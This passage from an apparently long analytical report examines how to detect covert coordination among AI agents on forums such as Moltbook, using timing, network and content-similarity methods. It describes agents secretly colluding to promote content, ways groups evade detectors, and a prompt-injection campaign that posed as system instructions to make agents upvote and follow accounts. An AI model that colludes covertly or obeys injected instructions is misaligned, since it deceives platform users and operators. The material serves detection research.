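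Fusion can also make it easier for a group to hide. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, point out that accounts can hide their real connections by performing many irrelevant actions alongside random users. If agents like hundreds of random posts, a fused network will link them to hundreds of honest agents. A multiplex network keeps each trace in its own layer, and community detection then looks for accounts that are close across the layers. The random likes add noise only to the layer for likes, so the group is still visible in the layer for memory citations.

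Analysts can also require a more specific match. Magelinski and colleagues found that some users strongly linked by shared hashtags were tweeting opposing views, so they counted compound actions, such as using the same hashtag and the same URL in one tweet. An equivalent for agents would be two agents upvoting the same post and citing the same memory entry in their replies to it. Matching on compound actions produces fewer accidental links, but it misses groups that coordinate more loosely.

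Timing can narrow matches further, since two votes for the same post within a minute are more suspicious than two votes a week apart. Many studies divide time into fixed windows and count a match only if both actions fall in the same one. The windows in Mannocci and colleagues' survey range from one second to 11 days. Fixed windows miss matches that cross a boundary. If hour-long windows start on the hour, votes at 9:59 and 10:01 do not match, but votes at 10:01 and 10:59 do. If windows last *W* minutes, two actions *d* minutes apart (*d* ≤ *W*) have a 1 − *d*/*W* chance of falling in the same window. The average chance over all gaps from zero to *W* is one half, which agrees with Magelinski and colleagues' estimate that fixed windows find only 50% of links when actions are spread evenly over time. They use a sliding five-minute window instead.

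Iannucci and colleagues do without a cutoff. In each layer, the weight between accounts *u* and *v* is

w(u, v) = Σₖ Σ_Δt e^(−βΔt) / (nₖ − 1)

The first sum covers every item *k* that both accounts acted on. The second covers the time gaps Δt between an action by one account and the next action by the other on the same item. Here nₖ is the number of accounts that acted on item *k*, so popular items count for less, as in TF-IDF. The parameter β sets how fast the evidence fades.

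Suppose β halves the weight every hour. If two agents upvote a post an hour apart and nobody else upvotes it, the pair gets a weight of 0.5/(2 − 1), or 0.5. If 101 agents upvote the post, the same two votes contribute 0.5/100, or 0.005. Each layer can have its own β. The researchers need no labels to choose it, because they pick the value that separates the communities most clearly.

### Results on known campaigns

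Most tests of these methods use campaigns that Twitter identified and made public. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (2023) counts more than 141 released datasets, with tweets from 2008 to 2021 by operators in 21 countries. The operators could be people, bots or hijacked accounts. A detector also needs ordinary accounts for comparison, which the releases lacked. To find these, researchers at Indiana University searched for other accounts that had used the operators' hashtags on the same dates and collected up to 100 tweets from each.

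*Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) provides comparison data for 26 campaigns, with over 13 million posts from 303,000 accounts that discussed similar topics at the same time. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) uses all 26 datasets.

Iannucci and colleagues ranked 20 methods by their performance on the 26 campaigns. Their four-layer multiplex method had the best average rank, 3.1, on a measure they call weighted precision. A method that links accounts that mentioned the same users at about the same time was close behind at 3.4, and it had the best average rank across all six measures. A simple count of shared retweets ranked last both on weighted precision and across the six measures.

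Weighted precision is the share of a cluster that belongs to the campaign, averaged over the campaign accounts in clusters of two or more. Campaign accounts left in clusters of their own aren't counted, so a method that found one correct pair from a campaign of 100 accounts would get a perfect score. The multiplex method's best cluster had low recall because the method tended to split campaigns into pieces, so it is better at showing an analyst where to start than at finding every member.

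*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) presents the Behavior Change model, which examines how each account's behavior varies over time, on the theory that members of one campaign vary in similar ways. The model represents an account's actions as a string of symbols, such as T for a post, r for a reshare and p for a reply, and the content of its posts as a second string. The best-performing version splits the strings into sessions wherever the account paused for longer than a set time, such as an hour, and measures how much each session differs from the one before.

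On the Twitter campaigns, the best measure of difference was based on file compression. If C(s) is the length of string *s* after compression, the distance between sessions s₁ and s₂ is

NCD(s₁, s₂) = [C(s₁s₂) − min(C(s₁), C(s₂))] / max(C(s₁), C(s₂))

where s₁s₂ is the two strings joined together. Suppose the sessions compress to 40 and 50 bytes. If they have nothing in common, the joined string needs about 90 bytes and the distance is 1. If they share most of their patterns, it might need only 55, for a distance of 0.3. The model sorts an account's distances into ten bins for actions and ten for content, giving 20 numbers. A classifier then labels the account according to the labels of the accounts with the most similar numbers.

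The researchers tested the model on 32 Twitter campaigns and on a botnet of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write its posts. They compared it with three methods from Pacheco and colleagues. The scores are F1, defined as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

| Method | Average F1 on 32 Twitter campaigns | F1 on the ChatGPT botnet |
|---|---|---|
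| Behavior Change | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Synchronized activity | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Shared retweets | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The averages conceal large differences between campaigns. Comparing retweets scored at least 0.95 on four campaigns and zero on nine. Behavior Change ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 and had the highest score on 24 of the 32 campaigns. A method based on a single trace can work almost perfectly when a campaign leaves that trace and fail completely when it doesn't. An analyst looking for an unknown campaign can't tell in advance which will happen.

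Behavior Change also had an advantage over the other methods because it learns from labeled accounts. The test held out one account at a time, so the training data included the rest of that account's campaign. Ariyarathne and colleagues found that patterns of change were similar within a campaign but differed between campaigns. The 0.88 therefore measures how well the model recognizes another member of a campaign that investigators have already exposed. It is weak evidence that the model can find a new campaign, which the other three methods attempt without labels. The researchers also reported the best result among several settings, which tends to overstate the model's performance.

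The test data contained equal numbers of campaign and comparison accounts, so flagging every account would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. That F1 is higher than the averages for hashtags and retweets. Precision would also be lower if campaign accounts were rarer. Behavior Change's average precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.88 imply a false-alarm rate of about 11%. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents with 20 colluders, a detector with that recall and false-alarm rate would flag about 18 colluders and 108 honest agents.

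### Why the scores may not carry over to agents

The labels record Twitter's judgment, so some comparison accounts may have belonged to undetected campaigns. The releases also end in 2021, before operators could cheaply run accounts on capable language models.

The ChatGPT botnet is closer to a population of agents, but the scores of 0.99 may not carry over to an agent forum. Ariyarathne and colleagues attribute them to the bots' similar content and to posting times that differed noticeably from those of the human accounts. The human accounts came from four older Twitter collections with no particular connection to the botnet or to each other, so they had little reason to retweet the same posts. On an agent forum, the comparison accounts would be other agents, many of them running on a schedule and reading the same popular posts, so the difference that made the botnet easy to find could largely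 disappear.

The traces that help detect coordination can differ between platforms. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) applied the standard method to 793,000 videos about the 2024 US election. Synchronized posting and shared hashtag sequences still led to suspicious clusters, but similar video transcripts did not, nor did Duets and Stitches, TikTok's tools for combining one's own video with someone else's. The researchers suggest that transcripts, Duets and Stitches were uninformative because ordinary TikTok users constantly reuse and remix each other's material. They had no labels, so they judged the clusters by inspecting them.

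Similar wording may be as uninformative among agents that run on the same model as remixing is on TikTok. Matching votes could also be uninformative if the model reliably prefers certain posts. Shared citations of an obscure memory entry might be more informative, unless the search tool shows that entry to everyone. These are guesses until someone measures how often honest agents match on each trace.

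Simulations can supply labels that platforms lack, because the experimenter decides which agents collude. Mannocci and colleagues cite work in which language-model agents play both ordinary and coordinated users, but describe such tests as limited in scale and standardization. A useful test for agent forums would give the honest agents the same models, software and schedules as the colluders. Otherwise a detector could score well by recognizing the software.

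## Agents acting at the same time

Every post and comment on a public forum has a timestamp, so timing is the easiest evidence for an outsider to collect. It is also easy to misread when the accounts are AI agents, because honest agents run on schedules and may react to the same event within seconds.

### Measuring synchrony

A co-action count is the number of times two agents act on the same target within a set time of each other. To find coordination episodes, an analyst counts the distinct agents that act on a target within each time window and looks for windows where the count reaches the threshold *k*. Sliding windows work better than fixed ones, which can split a burst of actions or separate two matching votes.

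One burst usually puts several overlapping windows over the threshold, so the analyst merges them into a single episode. The merged episode can last far longer than one window. If a different agent comments on a post every minute all day, every window qualifies and the whole day becomes one episode.

Correlation of activity over time can connect agents that never act on the same target. The analyst divides time into equal bins, counts each agent's actions in each bin, and computes

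r = Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σₜ (xₜ − x̄)² × Σₜ (yₜ − ȳ)²]

where xₜ and yₜ are the two agents' counts in bin *t*, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Suppose that over six hours agent A acts 0, 4, 0, 0, 4 and 0 times and agent B acts 1, 3, 1, 1, 3 and 1 times. Their correlation is 1, because both are busiest in the same hours. If agent C repeats A's pattern an hour later, the correlation between A and C is −0.5, but it rises to 1 when the analyst shifts C's counts back by an hour.

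Agents can share busy hours for innocent reasons, such as having owners in the same time zone. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) compares the daily activity profiles of 20 of the most active agents on Moltbook. None spread its actions evenly over the day, and several were active mainly within two to six hours. Cosine similarity between pairs of profiles averaged 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so a pair scoring 0.66 would be only one standard deviation above average.

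### Coordination episodes on Moltbook

In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) applied the episode method to Moltbook activity from 28 January to 26 February 2026. Their dataset contains 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments. By default, an episode requires at least five distinct agents to comment on or upvote the same post or comment within ten minutes, soon after that post or comment appears. They found 5,479 episodes on posts. On average, these episodes involved 8.78 agents and lasted about four minutes.

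The researchers then matched each coordinated post with control posts from the same submolt and a similar time, and also accounted for either the author's activity or the post's initial visibility. In their first five days, coordinated posts had about six times as much engagement as the controls (506% more).

Many of the episodes involved accounts connected with the platform. One X account, belonging to Moltbook's creator, was linked to 2,328 of the agents, and no other X account was linked to more than four. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to maintenance and testing. Excluding the accounts connected with the platform reduced the number of matched posts from 5,479 to 2,375 and the difference in engagement to 365%.

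The comparison is observational, as the researchers acknowledge. An interesting post can attract five agents in ten minutes and keep attracting more for days without any coordination. Part of the difference also follows from the definitions, because engagement in the first five days includes the comments that made up the episode. The average post in the dataset has 1.8 comments, and a post that received comments only from an average episode of 8.78 agents would already have about five times as many.

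The study also provides labels for training detectors, but these depend on Moltbook's spam flags. A post or comment gets a positive label if the platform marked it as spam and enough agents interacted with it in a short burst. An agent gets a positive label if it repeatedly took part in such bursts. Nobody checked whether the agents were colluding, and Mukherjee and colleagues say that unlabeled agents are not verified as benign. A detector that matches these labels perfectly might have learned only what Moltbook treats as spam.

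### Inconsistencies in the episode counts

A stricter threshold would normally produce fewer episodes, but the counts on posts do not fall steadily:

| Minimum number of agents | Episodes with a 5-minute window | Episodes with a 10-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,485 | 5,010 |
| 5 | 3,040 | 5,479 |
| 7 | 3,211 | 2,058 |

Merging windows could cause a higher threshold to produce more episodes. Suppose a post has two busy periods with a quieter one between them. With a threshold of three, the quieter period may still qualify, so all the windows merge into one episode. If the threshold is five, the quieter period doesn't qualify and the post has two episodes.

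However, merging cannot increase the number of posts that have an episode, since any window with five agents also has three. The robustness check lists 5,479 matched coordinated posts, the same as the number of episodes. If those are all different posts, each has one episode at a threshold of five, and a threshold of three must find at least 5,479 episodes, but the table lists 5,010. Merging can therefore explain the increase only if the 5,479 "posts" include some posts more than once. Another possible explanation is that the default setting used a different filter.

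Merging windows cannot explain the results for comments. The study reports 13 comment episodes with an average of 4.15 agents, which is below the threshold of five, and merging can only add agents to an episode. The researchers must have used a lower threshold for comments or counted something else.

The durations also conflict. Mukherjee and colleagues write that 98.33% of episodes last under 24 hours. The other 1.67% would then last at least 1,440 minutes each, which alone would make the average at least 24 minutes, not four. The percentage may instead describe how soon the episodes occur after a post is created.

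The length of the time window is uncertain. One definition requires five agents to act within ten minutes, but its formula counts actions up to ten minutes before or after a given moment, which is a 20-minute window.

The bursts may still be real despite these problems, but 5,479 is a poor estimate of how much covert coordination took place. At an average of 8.78 agents each, the episodes include about 48,000 acts of participation, and the dataset has 101,500 comments. The dataset can contain few upvotes, because its 158,924 engagement records are slightly fewer than its posts and comments combined. If most of the participation was commenting, the episodes cover nearly half of all comments, and a rule that broad probably counts a lot of ordinary popularity as coordination.

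### Scheduled agents and human prompting

The timing of a single agent's posts might reveal whether it is acting without human prompting. OpenClaw, the framework behind many Moltbook agents, wakes an agent at regular intervals through a mechanism called a heartbeat. The agent checks for anything that needs attention, acts if necessary, and goes dormant again. Li (2026) reasoned in *The Moltbook Illusion* that an agent following its heartbeat would post at regular intervals, while a person prompting it would make the intervals irregular.

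Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours have a coefficient of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a standard deviation of 5.2, so their coefficient is 1.3. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous, agents above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as mixed. Two versions of the paper, released five days apart, give quite different results:

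| | 7 February version | 12 February version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum posts per agent | 3 | 5 |
| Agents classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the change to excluding comment times and observing the agents for longer. Even in the later version, 82% of the 55,932 agents had posted too little to classify. Li also had no agents known to be autonomous or human-prompted to test the method on. In the earlier version, Li found that irregular agents were more likely to post promotional content and to have owners with no followers on X. In the later version, Li found no significant association between timing and either content or ownership.

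The main remaining test is a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But the shutdown itself makes agents look irregular. An agent with nineteen gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of variation of 1.45, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but does not mention removing the shutdown gap. Elsewhere, Li gives the opposite account, explaining a high share of regular agents after the restart by saying that scheduled agents resumed before their human operators re-engaged.

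Schedules can produce irregular posts even without a shutdown. If an agent posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, independently of earlier wake-ups, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on 20% of wake-ups has a coefficient of 0.89 and counts as mixed. It would have to post on more than 75% of wake-ups to count as autonomous. Limiting an agent's active hours also makes its posts irregular. An agent that posts every half hour from 9:00 to 16:30 each day has a coefficient of about 2.6, well above Li's threshold for human influence, although no human prompted its posts.

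*Form Without Function* (2026) reports that, of the 100 most active Moltbook agents still running near the end of its observation period, 99 had irregular timing, with a coefficient of at least 0.7. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a human to do by hand. Irregular timing is therefore weak evidence of human prompting. Li also notes that the method cannot distinguish manipulation from harmless testing or collaboration, and that an operator could schedule prompts to imitate a heartbeat.

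### How often agents wake

The sources give wake-up intervals from 20 minutes to four hours, partly because they describe different settings. Li's four hours is the minimum time between visits in Moltbook's instructions to agents. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw's default is 30 minutes, or one hour for agents that connect through an Anthropic login. An agent could wake every half hour for other work and visit Moltbook only some of those times. Owners can also choose their own schedules. The Moltbook agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), for example, were set to wake every 20 minutes.

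Li's data do not fit a four-hour cycle well. The agents classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour cycle allows only six visits. Two posts per visit would not explain the difference, because the gaps between posts would alternate between very short and very long. That would give an agent a coefficient near 1, too high to count as autonomous. At least half of these agents must therefore have posted more often than every four hours.

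*Fast Response or Silence* (2026) describes a direct test for a shared cycle that converts each timestamp to a position within a repeating four-hour period and measures how tightly the positions cluster. If every agent has a four-hour cycle but starts at a random time, the population as a whole shows almost no clustering. To find an individual agent's interval, an analyst has to examine that agent separately.

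Many replies on Moltbook are posted outside scheduled visits. In the same paper's data, 9.4% of messages received a reply within five minutes and 9.8% within an hour. Half of the replies arrived in under five seconds. OpenClaw can wake an agent immediately when someone mentions it, and some accounts may be running scripts continuously. The same message can therefore trigger several honest agents to act at almost the same time.

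### How schedules create false synchrony

Suppose 100 honest agents each wake every 30 minutes, starting at random times, and 30% of them comment on a popular post the first time they see it. The post receives about 30 comments in its first half hour. Any ten-minute window in that period contains 10 on average, twice the default threshold in *MoltGraph*.

The wake-up interval makes a large difference. The next table changes only the interval, with the same 100 agents and 30% chance of commenting. The figures are for a ten-minute window during the first cycle after the post appears.

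| Wake-up interval | Average comments in the window | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 15 | More than 99.9% |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 98% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 56% |
| 4 hours | 1.25 | 0.9% |

With a four-hour interval, an episode among 100 agents would be unusual in any one window, but not very unusual over a whole day of sliding windows. With 800 agents, the average would again be 10 comments per window.

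Detection is easier when agents start at random times. If all 100 agents instead use a timer set for the hour and the half hour, their 30 comments may arrive within a minute or two. A detector that treats tighter timing as stronger evidence of collusion would then give its highest scores to agents that share only a timer setting.

### Correcting for schedules and popularity

A better detector would flag synchrony only when it exceeds what the agents' schedules predict. If agent *i* has probability wᵢ of waking during a window and probability cᵢ of commenting when it wakes, the expected number of comments is

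E = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ

In the 30-minute example, the average is 100 × 1/3 × 0.3, or 10 comments, with a standard deviation of 3. Ten comments are unremarkable, while 25 would be five standard deviations above the average. The analyst has to calculate wᵢ for each window, because agents on a common timer may produce 30 comments at one moment and none for the next 29 minutes. A platform or operator can log wake-ups, but an outsider has to infer them from public actions and can't tell when an agent wakes and does nothing.

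This correction reduces false alarms but can still miss a small group. Five colluding agents would raise the average from 10 comments to 15, a count that honest agents alone reach or exceed in about 7% of windows.

A burst of comments may only mean that a post is popular. To judge whether the timing is unusual, the analyst can compare the post's busiest ten minutes with those of other posts that received the same number of comments. If posts with 30 comments typically have about 12 in their busiest ten minutes, one with 28 is worth investigating. Mukherjee and colleagues wanted to estimate how much attention a colluding group attracted, so they were right not to match posts on total popularity. Collusion may be what made a post popular, and comparing it with equally popular posts would remove that effect.

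Repetition is more useful for detecting small groups. In the 30-minute example, two independent agents both comment on a given popular post with probability 0.3², or 9%. If they wake within a few minutes of each other, their comments will be close together every time both comment, so repeated close timing adds little evidence by itself. How often they choose the same posts is more informative. The chance that a particular pair of independent agents shares at least 10 of 20 popular posts is about 3 in a million. The 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, and the chance that any pair does so is still about 1 in 70.

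The calculation assumes that the agents choose independently, so the posts should be unrelated. Two agents that specialize in databases might each comment on 80% of posts about databases, and would then both comment on 64% of them without coordinating. Ten matches across databases, poetry and cryptocurrency would be harder to explain by a common interest. The requirement also means that this method will miss a group that acts together only once, such as on an important vote.

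Very active agents can comment on many of the same posts without coordinating. The pair that appeared together most often in *MoltGraph* shared 211 posts; one agent had written 2,204 comments and the other 1,671. If each agent had put every comment on a different post, chosen at random from the dataset, the two would have shared about 64 posts. The excess is weaker evidence of coordination than it seems, because agents see and comment on popular posts far more often than obscure ones.

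*MoltGraph* also gives crowds too much influence when it combines episodes. Each episode adds log(1 + number of agents) to the connection between every pair of agents in it, which the paper describes as reducing the weight of large swarms. The logarithm only slows the growth, so a shared episode of 100 agents adds about 2.6 times as much as one of five. If popular posts are the main source of false matches, a crowded episode should add less than a small one.

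### Bursts from a few accounts

Some bursts on Moltbook are too extreme for an ordinary wake-up schedule to explain. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) traced 7,179 posts on 31 January 2026 to two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, and suspects that one operator ran both. The first campaign repeated a slogan about exchanging karma, Moltbook's measure of approval. It began with one apparent test post at 04:24 UTC, followed by 199 posts in one minute at 15:49 and 4,999 in one minute at 16:06. The second campaign, which reached 1,018 posts in a minute, used prompt injections that imitated system instructions to try to make other agents upvote posts or follow accounts. Moltbook did not yet use a CAPTCHA to check that accounts were agents.

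An episode detector would miss the posts because two accounts cannot reach a threshold of five accounts, and each new post is a separate target. Counting posts per account per minute would find them immediately. If agents had obeyed the injected instructions, the detector might have flagged those agents, because they would have acted together on the same targets. 10a Labs did not measure how many agents obeyed.

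Li found a later burst in the comments. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those in the first part of the study, almost all on 5 February. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were under a minute. Li takes this as proof of a single operator. It is good evidence of scripting, but separate scripts watching the same feed of new posts could also comment within seconds of each other. That explanation is less likely because the accounts usually reached a post about 12 minutes after it appeared, though a shared feed that updates at intervals could still produce such short gaps.

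Four accounts are again too few to meet the default threshold, unless other agents comment at the same time. Lowering the threshold to three would detect more small groups, but it would also wrongly flag many more honest agents. Timing also cannot identify a group when the platform does not record who acted. In Li's larger dataset, 174,282 comments, or 39%, had a blank author field.

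## Agents saying similar things

A colluding group can spread its posts over a day to avoid a timing detector, but its members still have to push the same message. Analysts can look for that message at several levels, from identical wording to a shared way of presenting a subject. Broader comparisons catch more reworded posts, but they also flag more honest agents.

### Five measures of similar content

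Suppose that a company's agents are secretly promoting a software library, and one of them posts "This library cut our build time in half."

Exact matching finds agents that post the same sentence. Analysts usually remove differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation before comparing posts. The method misses copies in which a language model has changed even one word.

Near-duplicate measures compare the words and short phrases in two posts, often with the TF-IDF weights described earlier. They would match copies of "This library cut our build times by half" but probably miss the paraphrase "Our builds take half as long since we switched", which shares only "our" and "half" with the original.

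Sentence embeddings can catch posts that paraphrase each other. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the analyst compares the lists by cosine similarity. A multilingual model can also match a post with its translation. But two posts on the same subject score high even when they disagree. For example, "This library halved our build time" could score almost as high against "This library doubled our build time" as against a paraphrase.

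Claim extraction reduces a post to what it asserts (e.g. the library makes builds faster), and stance extraction reduces it to the side it takes (e.g. for the library). Paraphrasing the post should change neither.

Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to emphasize. The company's agents might make quite different claims but always treat the choice of library as a question of speed, never of security. Rewording the posts doesn't remove this pattern, but an analyst needs a series of them to see it. Changes in an account's posts over time can also be informative. Republic World's *China Using AI-Generated Social Media Personas To Influence Taiwan Elections* reports that researchers found accounts that posted about food, animals and celebrities before gradually introducing pro-Beijing messages. Several accounts making this change at the same time would be suspicious, although honest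 accounts also post more about politics as an election approaches.

### What rewording does to detectors

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested the first three measures on campaigns whose members they knew. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, which are one-way feeds to subscribers, during the 2025 conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to the data. Each imitated the voice of a real channel and published ten ordinary posts a day about real headlines. In most campaigns, each also published four posts a day that pushed a fictional story, such as one about an invented relief group diverting aid convoys. One language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote all the invented channels' posts.

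The detectors counted matching posts between each pair of channels and adjusted for how much the channels published:

w(i, j) = c(i, j) / √(nᵢ nⱼ)

Here c(i, j) is the number of matching pairs of posts, and nᵢ is the number of original posts by channel *i*. A channel's score is the sum of its five largest values of w. Without the adjustment, big news channels ranked above the campaign's channels, because channels that cover the same events publish many similar posts.

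| Detector | What counts as a match | AUROC after each channel rewords the story |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Same text within one hour | 0.36–0.53 |
| Near-duplicates | TF-IDF cosine of at least 0.6 within six hours | 0.86–0.93 with distinctive names, 0.74–0.80 without |
| Embeddings | Cosine of at least 0.85 within six hours | 1.00 |

Exact matching identified the copied campaigns perfectly, so its drop to chance was due to rewording alone. Embeddings still worked when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

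Posting less often hid campaigns better than translation did. When each campaign channel pushed a vague rumor once a day, the embedding detector's AUROC was 0.94 if the channels paraphrased the rumor and 0.87 if each restated it in its own voice. Despite these high AUROCs, the ten highest-scoring channels included an average of only one campaign channel in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each campaign post matches one post by every other member and nothing else matches. A channel with four campaign posts among its 14 daily posts then has a tie of 4/14 to each of the five other members, for a score of 1.4. A channel with one campaign post among 11 has five ties of 1/11, for a score of 0.45. In a week of real data, the median honest channel scored 0.14 and the 90th percentile was 0.44, so about a tenth of honest channels score as high as the quiet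 campaign's channels or higher.

When set to catch 80% of the quiet channels that used their own voices, the detector also flagged 16.6% of honest channels. It flagged 29% of the open-source intelligence aggregators, which relay much of the same news, and none of the Israeli channels. Some of these groups had only a few members, so the differences are rough, but they show how a detector can penalize a community for sharing sources.

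The perfect scores may also overstate how well the detector would work on AI agents. A single model wrote everything in the campaign, while the honest channels were real. The detector was never tested on honest channels written by that same model, so it may have succeeded partly by picking up on the shared model rather than the shared story.

### How alike models write

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much models repeat themselves and each other. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, sampled 50 responses to each, and compared the responses using an OpenAI embedding model. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both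 produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Randomly paired responses scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this comparison makes the models look more repetitive than it should, since any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and vocabulary. They instead compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the text. These measurements, all made with the same embedding model, give a baseline for honest agents:

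| Responses compared | Typical cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Different prompts, different models | 0.109 |
| Different prompts, same model | 0.111 |
| Same prompt, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.71–0.82 |
| Same prompt, same model | 0.805 |

The figures come from different sets of prompts and models, so small gaps between rows mean little. Responses to the same prompt are much more similar than responses to different prompts. Using the same model adds almost nothing to the similarity when the prompts differ, and perhaps 0.1 at most when they match. An analyst who corrected for the model but ignored the topic would not account for most of the similarity that arises without coordination.

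A threshold of 0.8 would also count 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas as agreeing, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas.

They conclude that nobody has shown models to be abnormally uniform, because nobody has collected matched human answers for comparison. That comparison matters for claims about human creativity, but much less for detecting collusion, which requires distinguishing colluding agents from other agents rather than from people.

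### When every channel uses the same model

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation that shows how this uniformity affects a detector. They ran 100 agents on the Qwen model and gave them the styles and posting habits of real channels. The agents read each other's posts and replayed messages from 20 official and state-media channels. The researchers then added campaign channels running on the same model.

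Embeddings perfectly identified this type of paraphrased campaign in the real data, but in the simulation their AUROC was 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in the other. Across all the simulated campaigns, catching 80% of the campaign channels meant also flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 honest ones.

Dilution by ordinary posts explains little of the failure. The simulated campaign channels published more of these posts, about 45 a day instead of ten, but campaign posts made up about 8% of each channel's output. That is close to the 9% in the quiet campaigns, and embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.94 on paraphrased quiet campaigns in real data. The honest channels changed more, with their median score rising from 0.14 in the real data to 6.1 in the simulation. A score of 6.1 means that a channel's five strongest ties average 1.2. If two honest channels each published 100 posts, a tie of 1.2 would mean 120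 matching pairs of posts between them.

A real agent forum would probably be less uniform than this, with several models and thousands of owners giving different instructions. The simulated agents also had no memory beyond a six-hour feed. Even so, the result is a reason not to reuse thresholds that worked on human channels.

### Comparing agents with similar agents

An analyst can correct for shared models by asking how unusual a pair's similarity is among comparable honest agents:

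z = (s − μ) / σ

Here *s* is the pair's similarity, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of similarity for honest pairs with the same models, topic and prompt template. The prompt template is the standing instructions that an agent's software gives the model.

Suppose that 100 agents reply to the same 20 posts, and the analyst averages each pair's similarity across the posts. Forty agents run on model X, which gives very uniform answers, and 60 run on model Y, whose answers vary more. Six of the agents on model Y are colluding. Real models also differ in uniformity. In data from Jiang and colleagues, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.9 for 61% of requests, compared with 23% for another model. The similarities below are invented and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for each type of pair.

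| Type of pair | Pairs | Average similarity | Flagged above 0.85 | Flagged above 0.90 | Flagged when z is above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on X | 780 | 0.90 | 775 | 390 | 1 |
| Both on Y, not both colluding | 1,755 | 0.80 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| One on X, one on Y | 2,400 | 0.78 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Both colluding | 15 | 0.87 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the analyst finds most of the colluding pairs, but 97% of the flagged pairs are agents that merely share model X. A clustering method would report the 40 agents on model X as the main colluding group. Raising the threshold to 0.90 is worse, because it removes nearly all of the colluding pairs but only half of the model X pairs.

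The conditional test flags about 16 pairs, ten of which are colluding. Those ten all connect the same six agents, while the false alarms are scattered across the population, so looking for clusters in the next step would separate the colluding pairs from the false alarms fairly well.

μ and σ are hard to estimate. An analyst could run fresh copies of the model on the same posts, as in the test for committed agents, but an agent's profile may list the wrong model. The analyst could instead estimate them from other agents on the platform, although a large colluding group would raise the baseline it is compared against.

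The baseline should use the software's public template and leave out the operator's private instructions. If the company has secretly told its agents to praise the library, comparison agents given the same instruction will praise it too, and the analyst will find nothing unusual.

### Detecting machine-written text

On networks meant for people, an analyst can also look for signs that a machine wrote the posts. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) used this approach to look for small campaigns. Grimme placed GPT-generated messages in real message streams and tested several detectors that classify one message at a time. The best was based on RoBERTa, a language model often trained to classify text. Grimme then combined the results for individual messages by user, time window and topic, which recovered clear campaign patterns in the synthetic scenarios.

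Combining verdicts helps because independent errors average out. If a detector flags 80% of machine-written messages and 10% of human ones, a single flagged message is weak evidence. But a person who writes 20 messages should have about two flagged, so an account with 16 of 20 flagged is almost certainly automated. The same reasoning applies when the share of flagged messages on a topic jumps from 10% to 40%.

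*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports similar results on a botnet from outside the training data. A RoBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.714 on single posts from the botnet, and the version for detecting bots reached 0.972.

When Grimme applied the method to messages about the 2024 US presidential election, the results indicated growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This evidence is weaker than that from the controlled test because it was not known who wrote the real messages or whether they belonged to a campaign. Unconnected people who use the same chatbot to write about the same news could also produce a cluster of machine-written messages.

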